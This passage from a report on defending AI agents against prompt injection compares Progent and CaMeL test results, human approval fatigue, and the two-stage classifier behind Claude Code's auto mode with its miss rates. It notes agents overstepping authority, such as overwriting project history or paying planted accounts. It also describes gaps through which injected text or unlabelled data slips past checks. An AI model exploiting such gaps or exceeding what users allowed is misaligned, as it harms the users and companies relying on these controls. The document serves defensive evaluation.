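| Progent, original test | 1.0 | About as many as without it |
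| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | 4.2 | 27.1, against 45.2 without it |
| Progent, *SecureClaw* | 3.8 | 60.8 |

The systems still protected well in these later tests but were less useful. CaMeL's scores of 77% and 29.9% differ too much for either to predict how it would perform for a particular company. The later test used adapted versions of the code, and CaMeL depends heavily on how well a model writes the plan. A company considering one of these systems should first test it on a sample of its own tasks.

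### Approval by a person

When a check returns "ask", its value depends on the person who answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best evidence on this. In August, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

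The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check. But neither fact easily explains the fall from 17% to 5%, and the fall supports the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people who have approved dozens of harmless requests stop reading new ones.

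Many users turn the permission prompts off. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay attention when a request is rare and involves a real choice. A company should therefore require approval for only a few kinds of action:

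- payments or messages to a recipient the agent has not used before;
- deletions that nobody can undo;
- the release of confidential data outside the company;
- changes that widen an agent's own permissions.

A payment below a tight cap, or a deletion that stays reversible for long enough, seldom justifies an interruption.

An approval request must contain what the person needs to judge the action. "Allow the agent to make a payment?" doesn't help a clerk who has already asked the agent to make payments. A better request would give the amount and the supplier, and state that the account ending in 4471 came from this morning's invoice and differs from the one on file. The clerk could then phone the supplier on a known number. The checking software, not the agent, should write the request, based on the agent's actual tool call.

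SEAgent's prompts come close to this. They show the path the information took and the reason for the warning, and the default answer is to block the action. They also include an "Always allow this pattern" option, which creates a permanent exception. A user who clicks it out of habit disables that check for every later attack along the same path.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's alternative to frequent prompts is auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. In the experiment with the testers, this classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so adding one of these tired reviewers after the classifier would have caught about 5% of its misses.

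Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design. Actions that cannot change anything, and edits within the project's own folder, skip the classifier. The classifier checks all other actions in up to two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so a compromised agent cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and text planted in a web page does not reach the classifier directly. The table shows the error rates in March.

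| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of overstepping) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

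Later tests gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The miss rate across all of Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test with 72 injection scenarios, none of 720 attempts succeeded against current Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or less than once per 720 attempts. The attacks had also been prepared against an older model.

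A classifier can judge actions that are hard to cover with rules. A rule based on tool names is of little use for a shell, which can run almost any command, whereas a classifier assesses what the command would do. But the classifier cannot track where data came from, because it does not receive tool results. A classifier checking the invoice agent's actions could not determine whether the account ending in 4471 came from the register or from the hidden text. It also lacks the kind of guarantee that FIDES gives. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

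### Harm that a check allows

A check can't stop harmful actions that its policy fails to cover. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data without a label as trusted, so one forgotten label on a web tool would let planted text past the check again. A user who pastes a stranger's email into a request causes the same problem, because all of these designs trust what the user types. A check also misses any call that does not pass through it, such as one a thief makes directly to the service with a stolen token. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools without changes to the agent, but it then cannot control tools built into the agent.

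*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that adversarial text in a tool result may cause Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them. If the approver is a developer who accepts 97% of requests, the protection again depends mostly on the model that writes the policy.

Other harm, such as exaggerating an incident's severity in Kanchi's queue, involves no forbidden action. An attacker may also plant text only to change the agent's answer, for instance to make it describe a failing supplier as sound. Neither Progent nor CaMeL is designed to prevent that, because the person who reads the answer then makes the harmful decision.

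The invoice check has the same limit, since it would allow a registered supplier's bill for goods that never arrived. To catch this fraud, the company would have to compare the invoice with a record of what arrived at the warehouse.
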